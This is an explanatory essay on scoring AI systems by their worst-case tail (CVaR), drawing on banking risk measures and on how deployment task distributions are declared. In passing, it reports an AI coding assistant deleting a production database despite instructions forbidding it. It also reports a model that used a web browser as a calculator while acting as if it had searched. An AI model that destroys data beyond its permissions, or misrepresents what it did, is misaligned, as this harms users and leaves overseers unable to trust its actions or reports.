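# Scoring AI systems on the worst part of their deployment distribution

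## What a score on the worst tasks measures

The tail average of an AI system is its mean score over the worst share of the tasks it will be given in use, such as the worst 5%. In finance, the same measure applied to losses is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Most published test results for AI systems are means over all the tasks, and a system can have a very high mean but a poor tail average.

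A task is anything whose result someone can grade, such as a question with a known answer, a bug to fix, or a refund to process. The score is a number from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Many tests give only 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, while others give partial credit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software engineering tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of results for 173 models, two of which shared the lead at 79.2%, each solving 396 of the 500.

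A deployed system will face tasks other than those 500. Xu and colleagues treat the tasks as random draws from a wider population, and the published score as an estimate of the mean score over that population. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single figure without making clear which of the two they mean to measure.

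Someone about to use a system cares about the tasks it will be given and how likely each one is. These tasks and their probabilities make up the deployment distribution. An evaluator can never observe all of it, so they write down a version of it, the declared distribution, and draw test tasks from that. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows the deployment distribution exactly, and knows the system's score on every task in it. They must still choose how to combine those scores into one number.

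### Four ways to summarise the same scores

The mean is the familiar one: multiply each score by its probability and add up.

The tail average is the probability-weighted average of the worst outcomes, counted from the bottom until their probabilities add up to the tail fraction, α. Often the last outcome would push the total past α, so only the part of its probability needed to reach α counts. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a system scores 0 with probability 0.04, 0.5 with probability 0.08 and 1 with probability 0.88. The worst 10% includes all of the zeros and enough of the halves to supply the remaining 0.06, so the tail average is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.10 = 0.3.

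The quantile score is the highest score that at least a 1 − α share of outcomes reach. In the same case, with α still at 0.1, 96% of outcomes reach 0.5 but only 88% reach 1, so the quantile score is 0.5. The worst-case score is the lowest score of any outcome, which is 0 here.

In symbols, let S be the system's score on a task drawn at random from a distribution with finitely many outcomes, and let P stand for probability:

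- Mean: M = E[S], the expected value of S.
- Tail average: T(α) = (1/α) ∫ s(u) du, with u running from 0 to α. Here s(u) is the smallest x for which P(S ≤ x) ≥ u, which is just the score one meets a share u of the way along the line from worst to best.
- Quantile score: Q(α) = the largest x for which P(S ≥ x) ≥ 1 − α.
- Worst case: W = the smallest x for which P(S = x) > 0.

The tail average equals the mean at α = 1 and falls to the worst case as α shrinks towards 0. In the small example above, it reaches the worst case at α = 0.04, because at that value and below the tail contains only zeros.

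In this notation, α is the share of outcomes included in the average, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Bourigault and colleagues use this convention, but many researchers use the opposite one, in which α is the share left out. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), CVaR at 0.9 is the expected risk on the hardest 10% of tasks. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms from language models, uses α = 0.95 for the worst 5% of prompts. A reader who confuses the two conventions will mistake an average over the worst 5% for an average over the worst 95%.

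### Ten tasks and three systems

For example, three systems could have the same mean over ten equally likely tasks. With α = 0.2, the tail is the worst two tasks.

| System | Scores on the ten tasks | Mean | Tail average | Quantile score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 on eight, 0.5 on two | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 on nine, 0 on one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

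Each system scores nine out of a possible ten points. The mean depends only on that total, so it is the same whether the missing point is spread over all ten tasks or comes entirely from one.

The quantile score gives an odd ranking, placing the two systems that sometimes fail badly above the one that never does. This happens because eight of the ten tasks are enough to determine the score, however low the other two are. If B scored 0 on both of its bad tasks, its mean would drop to 0.8 and its tail average to 0, but its quantile score would stay at 1.0. A small change in α can also make the quantile score jump. At α = 0.19, 81% of outcomes must reach the score, and only 80% of B's tasks reach 1.0, so B's quantile score falls to 0.5. Its tail average is 0.5 at both values of α. The quantile score is still the right number for a promise of the form "at least 80% of tasks will score this well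 or better", which doesn't cover how far the rest fall short.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) calls Q(α) the "tail-robust variant" of mean performance. It defines this variant as the highest θ such that the system scores at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ, which is Q(α) with δ in place of α. This score would put B and C ahead of A, so anyone who took "tail-robust" to mean a tail average would draw the wrong conclusion about all three.

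The worst case does separate B from C, and for some purposes that is the difference that matters most. But it depends on a single task, regardless of how likely that task is. If C's failure came up once in a million tasks instead of once in ten, its worst case would still be 0. Majumdar objects that adding one adversarially chosen task to the set lowers the worst case to the system's score on that task, so it no longer allows a graded comparison between systems. Majumdar also proves that, for a finite set of tasks, the worst case equals the lowest mean that any distribution over those tasks could produce. This makes it useful to an evaluator who is unwilling to assume anything about which tasks will turn up.

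That leaves the tail average, which marks B and C down for their failures but cannot tell them apart. C's worst two tasks are a 0 and a 1.0, B's are two scores of 0.5, and both pairs average 0.5. Within the tail, the tail average is itself a mean and ignores how the points are arranged there. Bourigault and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If less-than-perfect outcomes are rarer than α, the tail contains all of them plus some perfect ones as filling, and with a top score of 1 the tail average is exactly

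T(α) = (M − (1 − α)) / α.

For C that gives (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.5. The formula also holds for B, whose imperfect outcomes make up exactly 20% of the total, the most the formula allows. Any two systems within this limit that have equal means must tie. A smaller tail fraction of α = 0.1 breaks the tie, giving B a tail average of 0.5 and C a tail average of 0.

On a pass/fail test, an evaluator can calculate the tail average from the mean, so it adds no information. If a system fails a share p of its tasks, its tail average is 1 − p/α when p is below α and 0 otherwise. The joint leaders in Xu and colleagues' snapshot each failed 104 of 500 tasks, so their worst 5% (25 tasks) are all failures and their tail average at α = 0.05 is 0. It is also 0 for the 171 models below them. A tail average adds information only when scores can fall between pass and fail, because the scorer gives partial credit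 or the evaluator averages several attempts at each task.

The rule about splitting the last outcome also matters here. *SHARP* defines its tail figure as the average over every outcome at or beyond the cutoff, which works well when ties are rare but fails badly on the ten tasks. For B and C, the cutoff at α = 0.2 is a perfect score, so every task lies at or beyond it, and the "tail" average is 0.9 for all three systems.

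Other labels need the same care as Majumdar's. The "robustness score" in *OccuBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, is a kind of worst case. It is the lowest of three completion rates under different faults, divided by the rate without faults. "Worst-k risk" in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averages the worst one, three or five sub-task scores. Because k is a count, the same k covers a larger share of a short list than of a long one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by defining each measure they report: the mean, the average of the worst 20% of runs, the minimum and the share of runs above a threshold.

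### Why evaluators look past the mean

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that calling a system safe means claiming that certain things will not happen, so the evidence has to come from the cases where they might. On this view, a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because those failures are exactly what the safety claim has to rule out. When the distribution of losses has a long tail, a system can also have an excellent average and still have rare, severe failures. Navaie compares AI systems with avionics and medical devices, which are certified by showing that specific failures stay below acceptable rates, not by strong mean performance. AI research has not fully adopted this practice. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers that Navaie coded alone, four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

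*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes a similar case about agents, systems that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Evaluators mostly report agents' mean success rates, which count a harmless formatting error the same as deleting someone's files. One of the paper's examples is the AI assistant of the coding company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper's overall reliability score combines its other metrics but leaves out safety, because averaging it in would obscure the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

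These are good reasons to distrust the mean, but weaker reasons to adopt the tail average in particular. If Navaie's 99.9% is the pass rate on a pass/fail test, the failure rate is 0.001, and the tail average at α = 0.05 is 1 − 0.001/0.05 = 0.98. The shortfall from a perfect score is twenty times what it was in the mean but still very easy to overlook, since 98% of the "worst" outcomes are successes. Evaluating a system whose rare failures are intolerable requires a far smaller α or a separate count of those failures. The tail average also reflects severity only if the scoring rule grades it. If a garbled report and a deleted database both score 0, no summary of the scores can distinguish them.

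### Where the mean is the right number

The score on the worst tasks should matter little to some operators, such as those whose failures are numerous, small and equally costly. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, set the price of an error at the amount a user would pay to avoid it, and add that to the cost of running the model and the cost of waiting for it. If every error has the same price, the expected cost of errors per query is that price times the error rate. They suggest a price of perhaps $1 for a search engine on a shopping site. Suppose such a site handles a million searches and loses $1 for every full point of score lost. Systems A, B and C would then each cost it $100,000 in errors, so it has no reason to pay extra for A.

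The same approach can address the example of the deleted files. Zellinger and Thomson's formula allows a separate price for each kind of event, so an evaluator could price a deletion at ten thousand times a formatting slip and still use an average. This is hard to fault for an operator who knows the prices and can absorb the losses.

Their own estimate for medical diagnosis illustrates how hard those two conditions are to meet. They multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by their estimate of the chance that a diagnostic error ends in a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500, to get a price of $333 per error. An insurer covering thousands of doctors could plan around that figure. It would be little use to a single uninsured doctor, who would pay nothing for years and then owe half a million dollars. The estimate also counts only the payout, not the harm to the patient. The failures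 that worry Navaie are even harder to price, because many of them would be irreversible and there is no record of past cases to show how often they happen.

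## Conditional value at risk, the measure borrowed from finance

The tail average is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure used by banks, with the sign changed. Banks apply it to losses, where higher is worse, so their worst 5% of cases lie at the top of the distribution, while an evaluator's worst scores lie at the bottom. Treating a score S as a loss of −S turns one measure into the other. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, define a "tail mean" for gains that is the same integral as T(α), and expected shortfall is minus that number. They also show that expected shortfall and CVaR, which researchers had defined in different ways, are the same quantity.

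### Value at risk and its critics

Expected shortfall came into wider use as a replacement for an older measure, value at risk. Value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. It is the equivalent of the quantile score for losses. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe it as the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, and find it strange that risk managers ask for the minimum when they could ask for the average loss in those cases.

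One objection to value at risk is that it ignores the size of the worst losses. If a loan has a 4% chance of default, its value at risk at the 95% level is 0 whether a default would cost 100 or 100 million, because the lender loses nothing 96% of the time. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the example of "naked" options, which an investor sells without holding anything to cover them. These carry a very small chance of an extremely large loss, which value at risk can miss.

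The other objection is that value at risk can be higher when a bank spreads its risks. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan alone has a 95% value at risk of 0, because it has a 96% chance of losing nothing. Together, the loans have a 92.16% chance of losing nothing, a 7.68% chance of losing 100 and a 0.16% chance of losing 200, so their combined value at risk is 100.

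Expected shortfall instead averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, those are the 4% of cases with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, which gives 4 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16% of cases with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100, which gives (0.32 + 4.84) / 0.05 = 103.2. This is well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate expected shortfalls.

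| Measure at the 95% level | One loan | Two loans, measured separately and added | The pair, measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all losses at or above value at risk | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

A regulator who sets capital requirements by value at risk would require nothing from two branches holding one loan each, but 100 from a single branch holding both, even though the bank has the same loans either way. Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that such a measure can reward an institution for dividing its holdings into smaller and smaller pieces.

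The middle row of the table uses the same rule as *SHARP*. For a single loan the cutoff is a loss of 0, so the "tail" includes every case and the average falls to 4. The rule resembles expected shortfall but still penalises pooling.

Value at risk does have an advantage when little is known about the tail. Sarykalin and colleagues note that its estimates are statistically more stable, because they do not depend on how large the most extreme losses are. If a bank models those losses poorly, the errors will affect expected shortfall much more than value at risk. But a lender who cares about the size of the losses still needs some way to estimate it.

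### The four axioms of coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. Write ρ(L) for the risk of an uncertain loss L:

- Monotonicity: if L is never larger than L′, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′).
- Subadditivity: ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′), so combining two holdings never creates extra risk.
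- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any h > 0, so doubling every holding doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any constant a, so a certain extra loss of 10 adds exactly 10.

Value at risk breaks subadditivity, as the loans show, but satisfies the other three. Expected shortfall satisfies all four. An example with 100 equally likely cases, where the worst 5% is five cases, shows why it is subadditive. In the five cases where the combined holding loses most, the first holding's losses cannot add up to more than its losses in its own worst five, and the same is true of the second holding. The combined total therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two separate totals. For scores the inequality reverses, so the tail average of a sum is at least the sum of the tail averages.

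The axioms also rule out some measures that look sensible, such as the traditional one that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss. Suppose a bank gets a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. The ticket can never cost the bank anything, but its mean loss is −1 and its standard deviation is about 9.9, so the mean plus one standard deviation is about 8.9. By this measure, a free ticket is riskier than no ticket, which violates monotonicity.

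Other measures besides expected shortfall are also coherent, however, including the mean and the worst case. Rockafellar calls the mean "feeble" and the worst case "severely conservative", and shows that even a measure that depends on only one chosen future is coherent. The axioms are a good reason to prefer expected shortfall to value at risk, but not to prefer it to the mean.

Some researchers have also disputed positive homogeneity. A bank that owns ten times as many of a company's bonds may face more than ten times the risk, because trying to sell them all would push the price down. Rockafellar therefore defines a wider class of coherent measures that does not require this axiom.

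### A formula that finds the cutoff by itself

To compute a tail average directly, an evaluator sorts the outcomes, finds the cutoff and works out how much of the last outcome to include. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a formula that does all of this in one step. Their original version covered only smooth distributions of losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, then proved it for distributions with any number of ties and jumps, which is what finite tests produce. Rewritten for scores, it is

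T(α) = max over q of { q − E[(q − S)⁺] / α }.

Here q is a trial cutoff, and (q − S)⁺ is the amount by which the score S falls short of q, or 0 if S is at least q. The formula starts with q, which would be the tail's average if every outcome in the tail scored q. It then subtracts the average shortfall below q, divided by α because the tail is only a share α of all outcomes.

The example from Bourigault and colleagues is a convenient check. It has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88, and its tail average at α = 0.1 is 0.3.

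| Trial cutoff q | Expected shortfall below q | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The highest value is 0.3, at q = 0.5. Raising q slightly raises the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the shortfall of every outcome already below q. The expression therefore rises while outcomes below q have a total probability under α and falls once they have more, so its maximum is at the boundary of the worst α share of outcomes.

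This is also how the formula splits the probability at the cutoff. The worst 10% includes only 0.06 of the 0.08 probability at a score of 0.5. With q = 0.5, those outcomes have no shortfall, so the share of them in the tail doesn't affect the result. The formula deducts only for the zeros, which gives 0.5 − (0.04 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.3. An evaluator who didn't split the group would have to include all of it, for an average of 0.04 / 0.12 = 0.33, or none of it, for an average of 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the correct figure lies between these two averages whenever the cutoff falls inside a group.

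Sarykalin and colleagues illustrate how a loss is split at the edge of the tail with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, which holds two and a half losses. The two largest losses each get a weight of 2/5, and the third largest gets 1/5. Similarly, in a test of 50 tasks with α = 0.05, the two worst tasks count in full and the third worst counts by half.

Sometimes a whole range of cutoffs gives the maximum. System B from the ten-task table scores 1.0 on eight tasks and 0.5 on two, so when α = 0.2, every q from 0.5 to 1 gives the maximum value of 0.5. The quantile score is the top end of that range, which is why a slight change in α moved it from 1.0 to 0.5. The tail average depends only on the maximum value, which barely changes when the cutoff jumps.

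In finance, the formula's main attraction is that a bank can search for the best portfolio and the best cutoff at the same time, often with standard linear programming. For an evaluator, the benefit is that any fixed q, even a bad guess, gives an ordinary mean that is no higher than the true tail average.

### Making the bad outcomes more likely

The same number has a second interpretation, which involves no cutoff. Suppose an opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes and wants to make the mean score as low as possible. The opponent can multiply any outcome's probability by anything from 0 up to 1/α, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. The lowest mean the opponent can reach is the tail average:

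T(α) = min over w of E[wS], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

In the example above, 1/α is 10, so the opponent first raises the probability of a zero from 0.04 to 0.4. The opponent then gives the remaining 0.6 to the scores of 0.5, raising their probability from 0.08 by a factor of 7.5 and leaving none for the perfect scores. The mean becomes 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. For one of the loans, the limit is a factor of 20, so the opponent can raise the chance of default from 4% to 80%, which gives an average loss of 80.

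Rockafellar's tutorial presents a theorem that every coherent measure has a description of this kind, so the measures differ only in which changes of probability they allow. The mean allows none, and Majumdar proved for AI tasks that the worst case allows all of them. Value at risk has no such description because it is not coherent. The tutorial gives the limit for CVaR as 1/α, but it uses α for the confidence level, so the limit there should be 1/(1 − α).

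For an AI system, the second interpretation gives a lower bound on the mean score when the task mix changes. If the tail average is 0.6 at α = 0.05, the mean score stays at 0.6 or above as long as no outcome becomes more than twenty times as likely as the evaluator declared.

### The Basel rules

The Basel market-risk rules are an international standard for how much capital banks should hold against trading losses. A 1996 amendment allowed banks to calculate this amount with their own models, using value at risk at the 99% level over ten trading days. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, trading losses at many banks far exceeded the minimum capital the rules required. The 2016 revision replaced value at risk with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, or α = 0.025 in the notation used here. Wang and Zitikis (2020) conclude from this change that expected shortfall is "currently the most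 important risk measure in banking practice".

Replacing value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% makes almost no difference when losses follow a normal distribution. The first is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss and the second is 2.34. The gap is larger for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme losses are more common. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, value at risk at 99% is 4.54 and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 5.04, or 11% higher. The change therefore raises capital requirements mainly for banks exposed to rare, very large losses.

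The rules also specify which distribution banks must use. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires banks to compute expected shortfall daily and to calibrate it to a period of stress rather than recent conditions. The bank looks back at least as far as 2007, finds the twelve months in which its current portfolio would have lost the most, and calculates expected shortfall as if those conditions had returned.

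Many of the prices that matter today have no records going back that far, so the bank first calculates its stressed expected shortfall from a smaller set of risk factors that do. It then multiplies the result by the current expected shortfall for all the factors divided by the current expected shortfall for the smaller set. For example, if the stressed figure from the smaller set is 50 million, and the current figures are 12 million for the full set and 10 million for the smaller one, the bank's stressed expected shortfall is 50 × 12/10 = 60 million. The ratio cannot go below 1, and the smaller set must account for at least 75% of the full figure on average.

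The Committee doesn't fully trust the benefits of pooling, either. A bank calculates its expected shortfall for everything together, then for each broad class of risk, such as interest rates or shares, and adds up the class figures. The requirement is halfway between the combined figure and that sum. If the two loans belonged to different classes, the requirement would be 131.6, halfway between 103.2 and 160. Subadditivity guarantees that the combined figure is no higher than the sum, but how much lower it is depends on the bank's estimate of how often losses coincide, which can be wrong in a crisis.

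Banking rules still use value at risk for the risk that a borrower defaults, measured at the 99.9% level over one year. At that level, pooling can still raise value at risk when the borrowers are safer. Suppose two independent bonds each have a 0.08% chance of default. Each has a value at risk of 0 on its own, because its chance of default is below 0.1%. The chance that at least one defaults is about 0.16%, so the value at risk of the pair is the full cost of a default.

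### Checking a forecast against what happened

A bank's risk figure is a forecast, and a regulator needs to know whether it was accurate. Comparing past forecasts with later results is called backtesting. Backtesting value at risk mostly means counting the days when losses exceed the forecast, which at the 99% level should be about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it describes the average size of losses that seldom occur. The Basel rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall, but they still require a bank's overall model to be backtested by counting the days when losses exceed a one-day value at risk.

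Expected shortfall also has a theoretical drawback, because it is not elicitable on its own. A statistical measure is elicitable if some penalty rule gives its true value the lowest expected penalty of any forecast. Squared error does this for the mean, and absolute error does it for the median. Value at risk is a quantile, and quantiles are elicitable too, so a regulator can rank competing forecasts of it by their total penalties, but cannot rank forecasts of expected shortfall alone this way.

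A short proof with two systems and α = 0.2 shows that no penalty rule can make the tail average the best forecast for every system. System C scores 1 on 90% of tasks and 0 on the rest, so its tail average is 0.5. System D scores 0.5 on every task, so its tail average is also 0.5. Suppose a rule did make the tail average the best forecast. Then 0.5 would be the best forecast for both C and D. If a coin toss decided which system handled each task, the expected penalty for any forecast would be the average of its expected penalties for C and D, so 0.5 would also be the best forecast for the mixture. But the mixture scores 0 with probability 0.05, 0.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.45, so its tail average is (0.15 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.375, which contradicts the assumption.

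Some researchers took this as a reason to replace expected shortfall with something elicitable. One candidate is median shortfall, the median of the worst losses rather than their mean. But the median of the worst 5% is the value at risk at the 97.5% level, so it doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond that point and can penalise pooling.

A better reply is to forecast the cutoff along with the average. Let q be the forecast cutoff, e the forecast tail average and x the score that turns up. The Rockafellar and Uryasev formula suggests the quantity

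y = q − (q − x)⁺ / α,

whose expected value is the tail average when q is right and no higher when q is wrong. Now charge the forecaster a penalty of e² − 2ey. Since e is never negative, the forecaster can do no better than choose the q that makes the expected value of y as high as possible, which is the true cutoff. The best e is then that expected value, which is the true tail average. The pair is therefore elicitable although the tail average alone is not.

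Elicitability also matters less for testing one forecast than for ranking several. A regulator can average y over many outcomes and compare that average with e. If the average is clearly lower than e, either the forecast was too optimistic or the cutoff q was wrong. If the average is as high as e, the forecast passes even if the cutoff was wrong, because an error in q can only lower y on average.

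None of this makes tail outcomes more common. At α = 0.05 and q = 1, a perfect score gives y = 1 and a zero gives y = −19, so a few failures can decide the test result. For very rare losses, the problem cannot be overcome. Losses should exceed a correct one-year 99.9% forecast about once in a thousand years, and the Basel Committee accepts that robust direct backtesting at this level is impossible. It tells banks to rely more on stress tests and other indirect checks.

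### Where the analogy with AI evaluation breaks down

The mathematics carries over to AI scores unchanged, because the formula and the reweighting guarantee hold for any bounded number, whether it is a sum of money or a grade. Monotonicity also holds, so a system that does at least as well as another on every task cannot have a lower tail average. Finance and AI evaluation differ in what the numbers represent and how people obtain them.

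A bank that loses 100 on one loan and gains 100 on another the same day has lost nothing overall, so it should measure the risk of its whole portfolio. An AI system's scores often belong to different people, and a perfect answer for one user doesn't help another whose answer scored zero. Averaging their scores can hide these failures. At α = 0.1, system C has a tail average of 0. If an evaluator groups its tasks into independent pairs and ranks the pairs by their average scores, 1% of pairs score 0 and 18% score 0.5, so the tail average rises to 0.45 even though the system is no better. The higher figure is right for a customer who always submits two tasks and cares only about the total, but it is misleading for everyone else.

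The tail average also relies on the grader to have spaced the scale sensibly, which may not be the case, because it treats two scores of 0.5 as equal to a 0 and a 1. This is less of a problem for a bank, since a loss of 200 is exactly twice a loss of 100.

Banks get a new outcome every trading day without extra work, and can compare it with the previous day's forecast. An AI developer may never learn how most of its system's answers turned out, because someone would have to grade them, and it may have replaced the model by the time enough grades have come in. The evaluator has the advantage in testing, however, because it can draw a thousand new tasks from the declared distribution and run the system on each of them several times, while a bank cannot rerun a past trading day to see what else might have happened.

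The most serious difference is that a bank knows what it holds today, while an evaluator doesn't know what tasks the system will be given. The bank's uncertainty is about prices, and it can apply the price changes of 2008 to its current portfolio to see what it would lose. An AI system's future tasks depend on who uses it and what they ask. Users may also change their behaviour because of the system, for instance by trusting it with harder work once it has done well on easy work, or by searching for inputs that make it fail. A new kind of system also has no record of a bad year to calibrate against.

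For prices with too little data, the Basel rules require a bank to devise a stress scenario at least as prudent as the expected shortfall it uses elsewhere. If its supervisor finds no scenario acceptable, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. An evaluator following the same practice would score the system 0 on any kind of task that it will encounter but the test cannot sample.

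## Declaring the deployment distribution

"The worst 5% of tasks" is defined only relative to a full distribution of tasks. Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent scores 0.95 on routine requests, such as seat changes, and 0.5 on requests from passengers whose flights are late or cancelled. If these harder requests are 10% of the total, they make up all of the worst 5%, and the tail average at α = 0.05 is 0.5. If they are 1% of the total, the tail average is (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.86. If the evaluator tests only routine requests, the tail average is 0.95. The agent is the same in all three cases, and its mean score ranges only from 0.905 to 0.95.

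An evaluator therefore needs to write the distribution down before testing. That means stating what the system is for, finding tasks, weighting each one, and recording what they left out. The document also needs a version number and a date.

### Intended use and its limits

Engineers of automated vehicles start from an operational design domain, the set of conditions they designed the driving system for. The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. A domain might include only motorways, in daylight and dry weather, below a certain speed. The safety claim applies only within that domain. This is reasonable because the vehicle can often enforce the limits itself. Its sensors can detect heavy rain, and a highly automated vehicle that can no longer continue must bring itself to a safe stop.

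The EU's AI Act (2024) starts from a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's sales material, instructions and technical documents all help define this purpose, so a company that advertises a system for legal advice would struggle to argue that legal questions fall outside it. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that departs from the intended purpose but may well result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

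The driving standard relies on keeping the system inside its limits, while the Act accounts for people using it outside them. The Act's approach is more realistic for most systems that accept free text. Passengers will ask the airline's agent whether it is safe to fly a week after surgery, even if the airline didn't build it to answer medical questions. The evaluator can leave these questions out if the airline has a filter that reliably sends them to a human. Otherwise, the evaluator should include them in the declared distribution and define a good answer in the scoring rule.

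Neither practice supplies probabilities. "Dry motorways in daylight" and "answering passengers' questions" each describe a set of situations, but the evaluator needs data to estimate how common each situation is.

### Where the tasks come from

Logs of past use are the most direct source for the deployment distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series to test whether old conversations could predict how often a new model would misbehave. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. After the release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

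They also checked how much of the error came from using old conversations by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own users and from users of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The two sets of rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test set-up and the live product caused bigger errors. The worst error was for the model using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, where they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

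This is a good match for only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, API use and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file. Attached files are the norm in some kinds of work. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew the tasks in *K-Bench* from the logs of a platform for scientists and found attachments in 125 of 178 sessions.

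Experts can also write the tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) says that human experts built Terminal-Bench, a popular test of how well agents work at a computer's command line. In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how closely Terminal-Bench and several other benchmarks match one group's real use. They sorted 76,155 sessions with OpenClaw, an AI agent for software developers, into categories, and compared each category's share of the sessions with its share of each benchmark. They used total variation distance, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

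The distance was 0.97 for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.80 for SWE-bench, compared with 0.27 for the tasks that Lv and colleagues built from the sessions themselves. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation. Someone there would learn little from Terminal-Bench about the worst 5% of their own work, but this may not hold for developers in general. Benchmark builders often skip this kind of check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Experts are still the best source for situations that the logs don't contain, such as a feature that nobody has used yet.

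Simulation is the cheapest source when a task involves a conversation, because a language model can play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark about airlines and shops. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

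The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all their details at the start, stay polite and seldom complain when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Vague and angry customers probably account for many of an agent's worst results, and if so, this difference matters more for the tail average than for the mean. Real customers may be harder still, since the people in the study were playing a part. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which used participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found simulated users to be unreliable substitutes for people.

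Better prompting may not fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, including hard ones.

### Weighting by request, by user or by stakes

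After collecting tasks, the evaluator needs to assign each one a probability. If every request counts equally, a few heavy users can dominate the result. Suppose ten travel agencies each send the airline's agent 99 routine requests, each involving €10, and ten individual travellers each send one request about a disruption, involving €1,000.

| Weighting | Travellers' share | Mean | Tail average (α = 0.05) |
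|---|---|---|---|
| Every request equal | 1% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Every user equal | 50% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Every euro equal | 50% | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Weighting by request is right for an airline that wants to know how bad its worst 5% of answers are. Weighting by user suits a regulator who thinks every customer should count the same. Weighting by stakes gives the average score on the 5% of the money at stake that the system handled worst, which an insurer might want. But if the scoring rule already gives lower marks for expensive mistakes, weighting by stakes counts the expense twice.

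Evaluators sometimes choose between sampling messages and sampling sessions without discussing the choice. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages, so a conversation with fifty messages counts fifty times as much as a conversation with one. Brueckner and colleagues sampled sessions and kept only the first message, so each session counts once, however long it was.

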